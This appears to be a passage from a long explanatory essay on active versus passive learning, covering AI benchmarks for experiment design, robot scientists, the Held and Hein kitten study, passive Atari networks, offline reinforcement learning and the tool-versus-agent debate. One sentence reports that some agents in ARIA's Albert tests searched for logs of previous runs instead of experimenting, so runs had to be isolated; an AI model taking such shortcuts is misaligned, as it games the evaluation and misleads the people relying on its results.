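A learner can also have trouble when the right hypothesis is on its list but it thinks that hypothesis very unlikely. Price and Zhou describe three rules that each assign yes or no to eight cases. The true answer is no for the first four cases and yes for the last four.

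- Rule A, with a probability of 90%, gives yes every time.
- Rule B, with nearly 10%, gives yes for the first four and no for the rest.
- Rule C, with one in a million, gives no for the first four, yes for the next three and no for the last.

C is the best rule because it makes only one mistake, while A makes four and B makes eight. But the learner gives C little weight at first and asks only about the last four cases, where A and B disagree. A is right about all four and C is wrong about one, so these answers favor A over C. Once B has lost almost all its weight, the learner turns to the first four cases, where C is right and A is wrong, and C recovers. A learner whose budget ran out before then would pick A.

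### Speed and reach

Most of these gains are in speed, because a passive learner reaches the same answer with more data. A million random tests locate the protein's turning point about as precisely as 20 chosen ones, so if somebody has already run the million tests, choosing new ones adds little.

The other possible gain is *reach*, the ability to get cases that never occur unless someone produces them. Suppose each of the eight genes is broken in one in a thousand natural strains of the bacterium. A catalogue of 10,000 strains will include about ten with each gene broken, so a reader could identify the gene responsible without any experiment, provided the strains don't differ systematically in other ways. The biologist's three tests would only be faster. Now suppose instead that resistance disappears only when four particular genes are broken together. If the breaks are independent, one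 strain in a trillion has all four, so the catalogue almost certainly doesn't include one and someone would have to make it.

In an intermediate situation, useful cases occur naturally but are rare. In a version of the line problem, Dasgupta adds a small fraction of extra cases that serve the same purpose as the distant points outside the circle. The learner then needs to ask only a few dozen questions, but it must first find the useful cases. If one natural case in a billion is useful, it must look through about a billion to find one, and if none are, searching won't help. A learner that can make up its own cases doesn't need to search in either situation.

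Learning theory mostly does not account for reach, because it weights each case by how often it occurs, so a rule that is wrong only about cases that never occur has an error of zero. This is a sensible way to score a spam filter, but not a theory that a chemist will use to design a molecule nobody has made.

Reach doesn't depend on who runs the experiment. If a laboratory makes the four-gene strain and publishes the result, every reader gains, including an oracle, although the published record covers only what people have thought to try. Experiments on causal graphs often provide both reach, by setting variables from outside, and speed, by setting many at once.

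When data are limited, a learner that needs less data because it chooses its own can learn things it otherwise could not. For example, an adaptive trial might be possible for a disease that has fewer living patients than a non-adaptive trial would need.

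## How well do current AI systems design experiments?

Choosing data saves effort only if the learner chooses well. To test whether current AI systems do, researchers compare a system's results when it picks its own experiments with its results when it is given data it did not pick. Most of these tests use simulated worlds, where experiments are easy to run and the researchers know the right answer. The researchers usually alter the laws of these worlds so that a language model can't pass by recalling laws it already knows.

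### Worlds with altered physics

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) presents 22 worlds in which particles move under hidden laws. In one, the force between particles weakens unusually quickly with distance. In another, it keeps switching between attraction and repulsion. A third contains ten invisible particles that pull on the others.

A language model has up to 16 rounds of experiments to work out each law. In a typical round, it chooses the starting positions and speeds of test particles and when to measure them, and the simulator returns their tracks with about 5% noise. The model can also propose a formula and have a program fit its constants to the data. At the end, it submits a formula and an explanation in words.

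To pass, the formula must predict the tracks of new particles with a squared error below a tenth of the tracks' variance. A second language model must also give the explanation at least nine out of ten on a rubric that people wrote. Eleven models made five attempts at each world.

| Model | Mean explanation score (0 to 1) | Worlds passed, one attempt | Worlds passed, five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
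| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.61 | 26.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.33 | 4.5% | 9.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.29 | 2.6% | 9.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.28 | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.9% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3 | 0.24 | 1.0% | 4.5% |
| Four others | 0.10 to 0.23 | 0% | 0% |

The best model passed about a quarter of the worlds on a single attempt, and half only when one success in five attempts counted as a pass.

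In the randomised mode, a program places the test particles at random, and the model only reads the tracks and proposes laws. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both did worse in this mode than when they chose the placements themselves, and Claude's performance dropped more. The open models did about equally well in both modes, so their own experiments helped them little more than random ones did. Wiemann and colleagues plot these gaps but don't give the numbers.

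The two strongest models also used their experiments differently. When Claude chose its own experiments, its explanations kept improving as its budget rose from 2 rounds to 16. GPT-5.5 was ahead with 2, 4 and 8 rounds. Its predictions kept improving after the fourth round, but its explanations and pass rate hardly did.

Random placement is a weak baseline. A physics student would probably try a sensible spread of distances and speeds, but the test does not compare the models with such a plan.

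### Why the strongest models failed

Two of Claude's attempts at the world with the switching force show how much the choice of experiment can matter. In the first, Claude noticed that the particles' velocities went up and down, measured them over much longer times, and found the law after four rounds. In the second, it guessed after one round that the force simply fell off as 1/r. It then measured over shorter and shorter times, during which the force hardly changed, so every result agreed with the guess. It submitted the wrong law after five of its 16 rounds.

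Wiemann and colleagues assigned a main cause to each attempt on the 11 public worlds in which Claude or GPT-5.5 made poor predictions. In eight of Claude's 30 such attempts, the main cause was that it ran experiments that could only measure what its favourite theory predicted, instead of ones that could tell rival theories apart. The same was true of only one of GPT-5.5's 20. GPT-5.5's failures more often came from never considering the right kind of law (nine attempts, against six for Claude) or from writing code that broke down when particles came very close together (eight against two). These counts are rough, because Claude Opus 4.7 itself sorted the failures.

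Neither model ever solved the worlds with hidden structure. In the world with ten invisible particles, no attempt proposed that they existed, although the models' training data presumably covered Neptune and dark matter. In one attempt, Claude measured an acceleration 6.7 times what the visible particles could produce and attributed it to noise and chaotic motion. GPT-5.5 added an invisible spring-like force towards the centre.

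Another world had three kinds of particle that looked identical but pulled or pushed with different strengths. In all ten attempts, the models' answers gave every particle the same strength. Releasing a test particle close to a single source would have exposed the difference, but neither model did this. In two attempts, Claude worked out separate strengths from its data but discarded them as overfitting.

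These failures resemble the case of the biologist who left the true gene off her list.

### Good predictions with poor explanations

GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions of the 11 models, but Claude Opus 4.7 explained more worlds correctly. On the public worlds, GPT-5.5's formula predicted well enough to pass in 35 of 55 attempts, compared with 25 for Claude. Wiemann and colleagues think GPT-5.5 tends to settle on a law early and then adjust its constants. A flexible formula with well-chosen constants can follow the tracks closely even if it describes the wrong mechanism, as happened with the model that predicted orbits without learning Newton's law.

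Some of the gap may come from the grading. In one world, the designers replaced the equation behind gravity with an unusual variant. Qwen3.5 proposed an inverse-square force, which predicted new tracks almost perfectly, but the judge gave its explanation five out of ten for missing the variant. Ordinary gravity in these two-dimensional worlds falls off as 1/r, so an inverse-square force was a sign of the variant. Qwen3.5 had probably found the right force and missed only the equation that produces it.

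The gap also appears with real data. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces SciLaws-Bench, a benchmark of 118 problems from current research. In the first part, models look for formulas that fit existing measurements better than the published ones. A program scores the fit, and a language model checks the formula against scientific requirements taken from the literature. When two models' formulas for the same problem differed in fit, the better-fitting one was also more scientifically valid only 54% of the time, counting ties in validity as half. In a nuclear physics problem, one model's best-fitting formula contained a resonance peak that does not exist.

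### Are chosen experiments better than given ones?

An earlier benchmark, Tianshi Zheng and colleagues' NewtonBench (2025), has 324 tasks based on altered versions of familiar laws, such as gravity that falls off with distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2. Wiemann and colleagues report that the leading models of the time solved about 30% of its complex tasks, and that even a little noise in the measurements halved their performance. But in one of Wiemann and colleagues' own worlds, Claude Opus 4.7 still explained the law well with 50% noise, because it noticed the noise and planned repeated measurements to average it out.

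Newer models are better at finding hidden laws through experiments, but they still miss most of them. In the second part of SciLaws-Bench, a model starts with no data and queries a simulator that follows a published formula with extra terms added. GPT-6 recovered the complete law in 42% of the tasks, and GPT-4o-mini in none. On problems whose published formula none of the 14 models could recite beforehand, they recovered that formula 61% of the time on average, but the complete law only about 12% of the time. In a task based on the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how a solution absorbs light, all 14 found the textbook formula and none found the extra terms. This part of the benchmark scores the structure of the law, while the first part scores fit, so the benchmark cannot show whether choosing their own data helped the models.

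In *SCIGAME*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) compared how well models find formulas from fixed measurements and from their own experiments. They took 20 classic laws and 24 relations from papers published between 30 April and 15 September 2026, and made an altered version of each. A model received no data, received four measurements that the researchers had chosen in advance, or ran its own experiments one by one. On the altered recent relations, GPT-6 Astra found the exact formula 9.7% of the time with the fixed measurements and 16.7% with its own experiments. Qwen3.7 Plus scored 6.9% both ways, while GPT-5.6 Terra scored 8.3% with the fixed measurements and 1.4% with its own experiments.

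Models had no preset limit on the number of experiments they could run, so some of GPT-6 Astra's gain may have come from having more data. This weakens the apparent evidence that choosing experiments helps strong models and hurts weak ones.

With eight measurements and a looser standard that required only accurate predictions, even GPT-6 Astra succeeded more often with the fixed data (65.3%) than when it ran its own experiments (30.6%). That comparison is unfair in the other direction, because it counts a model that was still experimenting after the eighth measurement as a failure, although nobody had told it to finish by then.

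Zhao and colleagues also tested a much easier version of the task, in which they gave models the original and altered formulas and asked which one held. GPT-6 Astra answered correctly in more than 95% of cases after only one experiment. The simulators had no noise, so one well-chosen measurement was enough.

### Forcing the model to compare theories

If models are good at testing listed theories but poor at listing them, a program could make them write the list first. *LLM-AutoSciLab* (Kabra, Abhyankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. A small language model proposes many possible laws, and a larger one turns them into a leading hypothesis and several alternatives. The program then runs the experiment on which their predictions differ most. After each result, it refits every candidate and checks whether the best one stays best when it leaves out or repeats some of the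 data. Once one law looks stable, the program switches to experiments that help estimate its constants more precisely.

The larger model was GPT-4o-mini, which is weak by 2026 standards. Alone, it found the correct formula in 6.5% of the NewtonBench tasks. The whole system found it in 67.6%. The best rival method, which did not use a language model, found it in 24.5%. PySR, a program that searches for formulas in fixed data, matched the numbers in 74.5% of tasks but found the correct formula in only 24.1%.

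Rival methods that also chose their experiments needed roughly two to five times as many queries to match the system's performance. Some of its advantage came from using PySR to fit its formulas. But when Kabra and colleagues removed only the step that looks for disagreement, performance dropped substantially on all three of their benchmarks.

The result is weaker in chemistry. On 57 simulated enzyme reactions, the system found the right formula 35.1% of the time, compared with 31.6% for Bayesian experimental design. Judging from the percentages, the Bayesian method was scored on only 38 tasks, including very few of the hard ones. The Bayesian method did better on the easy reactions, 78% to 56%, probably because its list of standard mechanisms already included the right one.

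Adding structure to an AI system does not always help. ARIA, a British research funding agency, built an AI scientist called Albert that divides the work among several roles, including proposing theories, choosing which to test and running the experiment. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes how Albert performed in five simulated worlds, each with about five hidden rules.

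- In a world of cause and effect, Gemini 3.5 Flash found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one.
- In chemistry, GPT-5.5 found all five rules and Gemini 3.5 Flash found two.
- In ecology, physics and genetics, neither found more than three.

These scores are generous because ARIA kept the best of three runs and did not penalise wrong rules. In a separate task, Albert had to mix 40 compounds into the best possible material with few experiments. Letting it write its own programs or remember successful strategies helped surprisingly little. Early on, some agents looked for the logs of previous runs instead of experimenting, so the team had to isolate each run.

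Martiño Ríos-García and colleagues examined how agents reason in more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific fields. According to *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), the agents ignored evidence in 68% of the runs whose reasoning was analysed, and revised a belief in response to refuting evidence in only 26%. This happened even in runs that reached the right answer. The choice of language model accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the software around it for 1.5%.

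That last figure seems to contradict the large gain that Kabra and colleagues got from software alone. The most likely reason for the difference is that their program refits every theory after every result and calculates where the theories disagree, so it does not rely on the language model to detect a refutation. Software that only gives a model more tools and roles still relies on the model to detect refutations.

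### Robots and real experiments

Computers have been choosing experiments in real laboratories for more than twenty years. In 2004 Ross King and colleagues described Adam, a robot scientist that studied yeast genes. For a strain with one gene removed, Adam's program listed the functions the missing gene might have had and chose nutrients to add. The robot then tested whether the strain grew, and the result ruled out some of the possibilities. The program weighed the price of each test against how well it would divide the remaining hypotheses.

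King's team compared Adam's way of choosing experiments with simpler ones. To reach the same accuracy, always running the cheapest test cost about three times as much, and choosing at random cost about a hundred times as much. Adam's choices were about as good as those of people given the same task. In 2009 the team reported that Adam had tested 20 hypotheses about which genes make certain yeast enzymes, and had confirmed 12 that nobody had evidence for before. People had written its model of yeast chemistry and kept the robot supplied.

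*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) distinguishes systems like Adam, which test explanations, from *self-driving laboratories*, which mostly search for a better product or recipe. Most recent closed loops with language models are of the second kind. In December 2025, for example, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had improved a standard method for copying DNA in bacteria 79-fold. GPT-5 proposed changes to the procedure, scientists at Red Queen Bio carried them out, and GPT-5 used the results to propose more. This is step three of the ladder because people ran every experiment.

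In a February 2026 study by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, GPT-5 designed mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, and Ginkgo's robots made and measured more than 36,000 of them over six rounds. The best mixtures cut the cost of producing the protein by 40% from the previous record. People chose the goal, handled the chemicals and improved the laboratory procedures, and the test covered only one protein.

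The saving is useful, but it does not show how much GPT-5's choices contributed. With robots that can test 36,000 mixtures, an ordinary optimisation program might also have beaten the record. Finding out would require the robots to test equal numbers of mixtures chosen by GPT-5, by such a program and at random. King's team made this kind of comparison with Adam.

### Do claims of autonomous science go too far?

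In a real laboratory, a system can also carry out an experiment and then misidentify what it has made. In 2023 researchers at Berkeley reported that their robotic A-Lab had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the measurements and concluded in 2024 that none of the materials was new, often because the software had mistaken disordered forms of known compounds for new ordered ones.

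Bisht and colleagues, two of whom also wrote the study of agents' reasoning, argue that such systems are useful collaborators but not autonomous scientists. In the best-known successes, people specified the problem, supplied the data and decided what would count as success. Bisht and colleagues also note that scientists had independently made only 736 of the 2.2 million crystals proposed by GNoME, a Google DeepMind program. Nobody has tried to make most of the others, so these figures show that far more crystals have been predicted than tested, not that the predictions usually fail.

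In one experiment, 12 leading models read about a hundred papers and proposed new hypotheses. For papers on materials, ten hypotheses from one model contained the equivalent of 2.9 distinct ideas, while ten hypotheses from ten different models contained only 3.6. If the models tend to think of the same theories, consulting several of them will do little to supply a theory that one model missed.

Bisht and colleagues doubt that larger models and better software will be enough. They want training that preserves unusual ideas, records of failed experiments, and a public register where AI systems enter their hypotheses before testing them. GPT-6 did better than GPT-4o-mini on tests with hidden laws, which suggests that better models improve at this part of the work. But those tests supply the question, the variables and a simulator that never breaks, so they are weak evidence of how well a model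 can choose a problem or run a laboratory. King is more optimistic. He thinks machines can already do each part of science and that the remaining problem is to combine them, although he writes that people are still better at recognising which questions are important.

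## Can a learner rely on records of what others did?

Scientists have run very few of the experiments they rely on. A chemist who looks up a boiling point relies on someone else's measurement, and if it was done carefully, she would learn nothing more by repeating it. Claim (c), that the learner must act itself, implies that a learner who produces data sometimes learns more from them than one who only receives them. The fairest test gives two learners the same data and lets only one of them choose the actions. Researchers have tried this with kittens, game-playing programs and people, and the learner that only watches has often done worse. But the reasons differ, and most have little to do with who performs the action.

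### Learning to experiment by imitation

The best evidence that a learner can rely on records comes from Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*. They asked whether a program could learn to experiment purely from records of someone else's experiments.

One experiment used small artificial worlds with five variables, A to E. The causal graph and the strength of each link vary from world to world. The program gets five turns to experiment, and on each turn it can set one variable to 4 or −4 and see how the others respond. It then finds out which variable it has to make as large as possible, and intervenes again to do so.

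The learner trained on records of an expert, a hand-written program that sets each variable once, works out the graph and then makes the best possible move. Training rewarded the learner only for matching the expert's next action, and the learner never acted in the training worlds itself.

In those worlds D never affected E, even indirectly, though a common cause could make the two vary together. In the test worlds, other variables could influence E mainly through D. Suppose that raising A by 1 raises D by 1.5, and raising D by 1 raises E by 1.8. Setting D to 4 brings E to about 7.2, but setting A to 4 brings D to 6 and E to about 10.8. To discover that setting A is better, the program has to detect an influence that appeared in no training record and trace it back to A. It could not simply treat D like the other variables, because the network had a separate input and separate actions for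 each one.

The program earned close to the maximum reward in the test worlds. Its choices matched the expert's more often than four simpler rules did, such as repeating the setting that had given the highest value before, or setting the variable most strongly correlated with the goal. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered, and the program learned to experiment on exactly those five, even for combinations missing from its records.

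The records had to be varied. The main experiment trained the program on 1,277 different graph structures. With 428 it performed less well in new worlds, and with 195 it performed badly.

The program's performance also fell sharply when Lampinen and colleagues let it only watch the variables in each new world change on their own, without intervening. This shows that learning a new causal graph requires interventions (claim (a)). It does not show that the program had to carry them out itself, because nobody tested a version in which someone else set the five variables and gave it the results. The expert's routine was a fixed sweep through the variables, so a table of those results would have contained the same information.

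Explanations mattered more in a harder task, where a program earned a reward for picking the odd one out among objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. Only one feature counted, and the program wasn't told which, but it could test which one it was by changing an object's features with a magic wand. Programs learned this much better if, during training, they also had to predict a sentence explaining each result, for instance that shape was the feature that counted.

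Explanations could help a learner choose between rules that fitted the records equally well. In one set of records, every rewarded object differed from the others in colour, shape and texture, so any of the three could have been the rule. Programs that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the odd shape, while those that had learned to predict explanations about texture chose the one with the odd texture. The explanations supplied an assumption missing from the records, as knowledge of how doctors prescribe can do for hospital records.

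Lampinen and colleagues also tried Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. They gave it four example games in which the feature that mattered alternated between two of the three, then tested it on a game in which the third mattered. It succeeded only when the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

Later results are mixed. Butkus and Kriegeskorte's small language model answered counterfactual questions after reading about interventions, which supports the idea that records can teach causal reasoning. Xun's models let correlations override the interventions they had read about, which suggests that the result depends on the mix of correlations and interventions in the records. In Lampinen's worlds the expert always experimented properly before acting, whereas real archives hold far more correlations than experiments. The strongest current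 models design useful experiments in simulated worlds, but developers also train them by reinforcement learning, so this doesn't show how much of that ability came from reading.

### The carried kitten

The classic evidence against learning from records is an experiment published in 1963 by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein. They raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs on a lighted carousel for three hours a day. One kitten in each pair walked while a mechanism carried the other along an equivalent path in a small carriage, so both saw much the same things.

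Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a surface with a shallow drop on one side and an apparently deep one on the other. The kittens that had walked could tell the two sides apart, but those that had been passengers showed no sign that they could.

In *Rediscovering Richard Held*, Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo (2020) describe a follow-up in which each kitten used one eye while walking and the other while riding. Each kitten later passed the cliff test with the first eye and failed with the second. Reluctance to move, caused by riding, therefore cannot by itself explain the failures.

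But other researchers had trouble replicating the carousel result, and one team thought the passenger kittens had been bored. They gave some passengers toy cars to watch and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads. Both groups could judge depth afterwards, while kittens that got the same amount of light but had nothing interesting to look at could not. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* (Froese and Ortiz-Garin, 2020) points out that the kittens that learned could still move their heads and eyes. So it is doubtful that a kitten has to walk to learn to judge depth, but it may still have to move some part of its body.

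A larger problem is that the two kittens on the carousel received different data. The walking kitten received signals from its own legs along with the changing view, and could learn how the two were related. The passenger had only the view. Froese and Ortiz-Garin mention that it may have seen depth perfectly well but not learned to connect what it saw with how to move. They find a similar flaw in a modern version with pairs of mice in virtual reality. The passive mouse walked on a ball while its screen showed the other mouse's journey, so its steps did not match its view.

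Froese and Ortiz-Garin tried to give active and passive perceivers the same movement, using 35 pairs of blindfolded people. Each pair held sensors that were fixed to the same sliding bar and vibrated according to an object's distance. One person moved the bar while the other let it carry their hand, and both judged which of two objects was wider. The experiment found no evidence that moving the bar yourself makes a special contribution to perception. It was a pilot, and several people said they had solved the task without really perceiving widths, so it doesn't settle much.

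The carousel experiment therefore supports a narrow version of claim (c). A learner that has to control a particular body needs data about that body, and the easiest way to get them is to move it. This is true of a robot and of the student surgeon learning to stitch, but a system that answers questions about the strength of a suture doesn't need such data, because it has no hands to control.

### Two networks, one game

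In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) adapted the kitten experiment for machines, but unlike the kittens, their learners received the same data. Their programs played Atari video games. Each program was a neural network that estimated how many points every possible move would eventually bring. It usually played the move with the highest estimate and occasionally played a random one.

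Researchers trained two networks of the same design from different random starting points. Only one, the active network, played during training, but both learned from the same recorded moves in the same order. When the passive network played, it generally did much worse than the active one across a suite of 57 games. After 100 million steps of play, the two networks rated different moves highest in more than three-quarters of situations, on average.

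Suppose, for example, that in some position moving left is worth 100 points and moving right only 20. The active network has mostly gone left, so both networks estimate left correctly but have little data about right. The active network happens to estimate right at 10, so it keeps going left. The passive network happens to estimate right at 120. If the passive network were choosing the moves, it would go right, score 20 and correct the mistake. But it learns from the active network's moves, which rarely go right, so the mistake remains, and when the passive network plays for real it goes right every time.

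Ostrovski and colleagues tested this explanation. The passive network did better, relative to the active one, when the active network made more random moves, because the record then included more of the inferior options. Extra training on the same data made the passive network worse. Most of the gap remained in all but the easiest games, even when the passive network received the same training targets as the active one.

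In one version of the experiment, researchers copied a network that already played well, froze the original, and trained the copy on the original's play. Although the copy started with the same skills and learned from games played as it would have played them, its performance collapsed in all but the easiest games. It had almost no data on the moves the original avoided, so its estimates of how good those moves were could drift upwards without being corrected.

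The passive network's performance gap shrank substantially when 10% to 20% of its data came from its own play, and disappeared when half did. Ostrovski and colleagues conclude that interaction is mostly necessary for networks of this kind to learn to act.

This is the strongest evidence for claim (c) in a machine, but it supports a weaker reading equally well. The network's own play helps because it shows what happens after the moves the network overrates. If another player tried those moves and reported the scores, the network would presumably benefit as much. Ostrovski and colleagues also trained the passive network to copy all the active network's estimates, including those for moves the active network hadn't made. The gap between the two networks then shrank greatly and in some games closed. So a learner can do without much of its own experience if it has an expert's estimates of the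 bad moves as well as a record of the good ones.

The amount of data matters too. The passive network learned from a rolling store of the last million moves. Ostrovski and colleagues note that another group got strong results from a fixed record of all 200 million moves in a training run, and suggest that the larger record explains the difference.

### What a record has to contain

Offline reinforcement learning is learning to act from a fixed record. Researchers in the field describe the problem in terms of *coverage*, the extent to which the record contains the situations and actions the learner needs to know about.

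Suppose a hospital has given painkiller P to thousands of patients and painkiller Q to thousands of others, and each helped 60% of them. No doctor there has given a patient both. The records are consistent both with the combination helping 90% of patients and with it stopping their breathing. Records of another million patients who took only one of the drugs would not help determine which is true. Pharmacologists might be able to suggest an answer, but only by using other data.

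The same difficulty arises with computer systems. Hammar and Stadler (2025), in *Online Identification of IT Systems through Active Causal Learning*, note that monitoring a running service yields measurements only under its current operating conditions. If the operators have always given it plenty of processing power, they can't tell from the logs how slowly it would respond with half as much. Hammar and Stadler's method briefly changes such settings on the running service to measure the effects.

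When an action is rare rather than absent, more data can help. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, summarise earlier work on tasks that last H steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of recorded attempts the learner needs is

H³ / (d × ε²)

where ε is the shortfall from the best possible score that it will tolerate, and d is the probability that an attempt contains the rarest combination of situation and action. If that combination becomes ten times rarer, the learner needs ten times as many attempts. If it never occurs, d is zero and no number is enough.

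A record of what others did can contain very few examples of the combination a learner needs. Xiao and colleagues base their proof on a puzzle like a combination lock. Suppose the lock has ten steps with four buttons at each, and only one button moves the lock forward while the others lead to a dead end. A record of random button presses contains about one success per million attempts. A learner that chooses each attempt after seeing the last one can repeat the presses it knows are right and then test the next button, so it needs at most four attempts per step, or 40 in all.

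They prove that collecting data with a policy fixed in advance, without knowing the environment, leads to this kind of exponential growth, and that pressing buttons at random is the best such policy. Starting from a good policy doesn't avoid the growth if the aim is to halve that policy's remaining shortfall. But the growth disappears when the task has few steps or few situations. With a single choice, as in a simple drug trial, fixed and adaptive data collection are about equally good. The growth also disappears if the collector can set the lock to any step directly, since there are then only 40 combinations of step and button to test.

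*Exponential Lower Bounds for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, 2020) shows that a learner limited to a fixed dataset can need exponentially more data than one that chooses its actions as it learns. This holds for some tasks even when the dataset gives the exact consequences of every action in it, and someone who knows the general type of problem has picked the best possible dataset beforehand. The crucial information in these tasks sits in a tiny region whose location differs from case to case. An adaptive learner can find it easily by using the result of each action to choose the next.

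These theorems apply less directly to science than they may seem to, because they assume that the collector settles the plan in advance, whereas scientists read one another's results and adjust. Once somebody has opened the lock and published the sequence, a reader needs only that one report to open it. The scientific record is more like the log of an active learner, with a lot of detail about the paths people followed and little about the alternatives. That can be enough to repeat a success, but the Atari networks show how badly a learner can go wrong when it departs from those paths.

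### When one person chooses and another watches

Psychologists use *yoked* designs, in which one person chooses what to look at and a partner sees the same things in the same order. In *Is It Better to Select or to Receive?* (2014), Doug Markant and Todd Gureckis had people learn to sort circles that varied in size and in the angle of a line through the middle. Some designed circles to ask about, and their yoked partners saw the same circles and answers. The choosers learned the rule better than their partners when it depended on one feature, such as size, but not when it combined size and angle.

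Greater attention is the obvious explanation, as with the kittens, and may be part of the answer, but Markant and Gureckis favour another. People tend to hold one hypothesis at a time and choose examples that test it, so their examples may not help someone with a different hypothesis. Suppose Anna thinks that large circles belong to one group, and asks about circles around the size where she expects the boundary, all with flat lines. If her partner Ben suspects that small circles with steep lines also belong to that group, none of her examples will tell him whether he is right.

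Ben's difficulty is like that of the passive Atari network, since in both cases the data correct somebody else's mistakes. The remedy is also similar, because Ben would catch up if Anna asked about one or two circles for him. An ideal reasoner would not have this difficulty, because it would consider both hypotheses from the start and draw the same conclusion from Anna's circles whoever had chosen them. A machine that considers many hypotheses at once should therefore be hurt less than a person by reading records instead of choosing what to test, but AI systems that settle on one theory early would be hurt a good deal.

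The person who acts may also have the advantage of knowing the reason for the action. A doctor who tossed a coin to choose the treatment can rule out confounding, unlike someone who reads only that the patient got the drug. But the doctor can tell others about the coin toss in a single sentence. *Causality in the human niche* (Lange and Kording, 2025) lists demonstration and explanation, alongside intervention, among the ways people learn about causes.

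### What the scientific literature gives an oracle

An oracle that has read the literature has seen the results of more interventions than any person could carry out in a lifetime. The papers usually also explain why the experimenters did what they did, how they assigned the treatments, and what they think the result means. This record is much richer than the one the passive Atari network had, because it includes explanations, which helped Lampinen's programs so much, and the work of thousands of people who each tested a different idea.

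The published record is also biased, because journals prefer successes. Suppose laboratories test 100 compounds, ten of which work. Their tests detect 80% of those ten and wrongly pass 5% of the other 90. That gives eight true successes and four or five false ones, so if the laboratories publish only successes, more than a third of the published results are wrong. A reader who knows about the bias can discount every claim, but can't tell which ones are false, or whether the other 87 compounds failed or nobody tested them. The Atari results suggest that this loss is serious, since the passive network did relatively better when the record contained more bad moves. Laboratory notebooks and trial registers would fill part of the gap, if an oracle's developers could get them.

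Written reports also leave out skills that their authors don't know how to describe. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser, and found that none had succeeded from written sources alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who already had a working one. An oracle doesn't need to build lasers, so the missing skills limit its understanding of light much less than its usefulness to someone working in a laboratory. It may, for example, be unable to explain why a procedure that looks correct on paper keeps failing.

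Records can't supply the results of experiments that nobody thought of or wanted to pay for. Laboratories test drugs more often when a company can sell them, and they have studied some genes in thousands of papers and others in hardly any. An oracle can reason from similar cases and will often be right, but it will err most often where the records are sparsest. It may be confident there too, just as the passive Atari network overrated moves it had rarely seen.

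## Does agency make a system a better learner?

Existing records often have the least data where a learner most needs it, so a system that can collect the missing data should end up knowing more than one that can't. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern extends this idea into a general argument for claim (d), that goal-directed systems learn better.

### Gwern's argument

The essay responds to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. The forum post *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* traces the debate to 2012, when Karnofsky criticised the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. He described both as programs that first calculate which action would score best on some measure, given the data. A tool then displays that action, as Google Maps does with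 a route, while an agent carries it out. Programmers can separate the two steps, so Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default.

Karnofsky's tool, which is effectively an oracle, uses all its intelligence for calculation. Gwern replies that the calculation itself involves many decisions, such as which data to learn from. An image classifier that has seen 99 dogs and one cat will learn much more from a second cat than from a hundredth dog. A system that treats every example alike wastes most of its effort, and Gwern finds similar choices at every level of a system.

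| What the system chooses | Example | What the choice touches |
|---|---|---|
| How to compute an answer | Look twice at the blurred part of a picture, or compute for longer on a hard case | Only the machine |
| How to train | Pick the most useful stored examples, or change the size of each adjustment | Only the machine |
| How to build the network | Try many designs and keep the best | Only the machine |
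| Which new data to request | Ask a person to label an ambiguous photo | People outside, who supply an answer |
| What to try in the world | Move a robot arm, or shift patients to the better treatment during a trial | The world itself |

The methods that teach a program to choose moves in a game can also teach it to make any of these choices. Gwern concludes that a system that controls more of them will be more intelligent as well as more useful, and that its advantage will probably grow with more computing power and data.

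Gwern also argues, in a short proof, that the best possible agent does at least as well as the best possible tool, because an agent can always restrict itself to answering questions. This holds if the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless, but real developers have limited budgets, and an agent uses part of the budget to learn how to choose actions. Gwern concedes that an agent may need more or less data than a tool, and sometimes far more computation. He calls reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch".

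The first three rows of the table are compatible with being an oracle. One of Gwern's main examples of an action is deciding which words in a sentence to attend to, but ordinary language models learn to do this just by predicting text. If that counts as agency, proposed oracles already have it. The last two rows involve the outside world, but their benefit comes from choosing data well, which is claim (b). For example, a formula can choose the next patient's treatment in a trial without any goal beyond that trial.

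### Barak's reply

In a 2023 post, *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"*, and in the comments below it, Boaz Barak compares a language model trained to predict text to a forklift. A forklift has no plans of its own, but a person driving one can lift more than a champion weightlifter. Barak thinks a person can use the model's intelligence in the same way, and so can an agent that developers build with a little further training.

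Barak accepts that agents are useful and that people will build them, so his disagreement with Gwern is about where the intelligence comes from. By his estimate, 99.9% of the computation behind GPT-3.5 went into predicting the next token of a fixed body of text. If intelligence grows with computation, most of it must come from prediction, because nobody could run trillions of training steps if each had to wait for an action to earn a reward. Barak also thinks there is no obvious limit to what a model can learn from prediction. A model that could read a year's physics papers and predict the next one would have to know a great deal of physics.

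But if the next paper reports an experiment whose outcome can't be inferred from the earlier papers, even a perfect predictor can only assign probabilities to the possible results.

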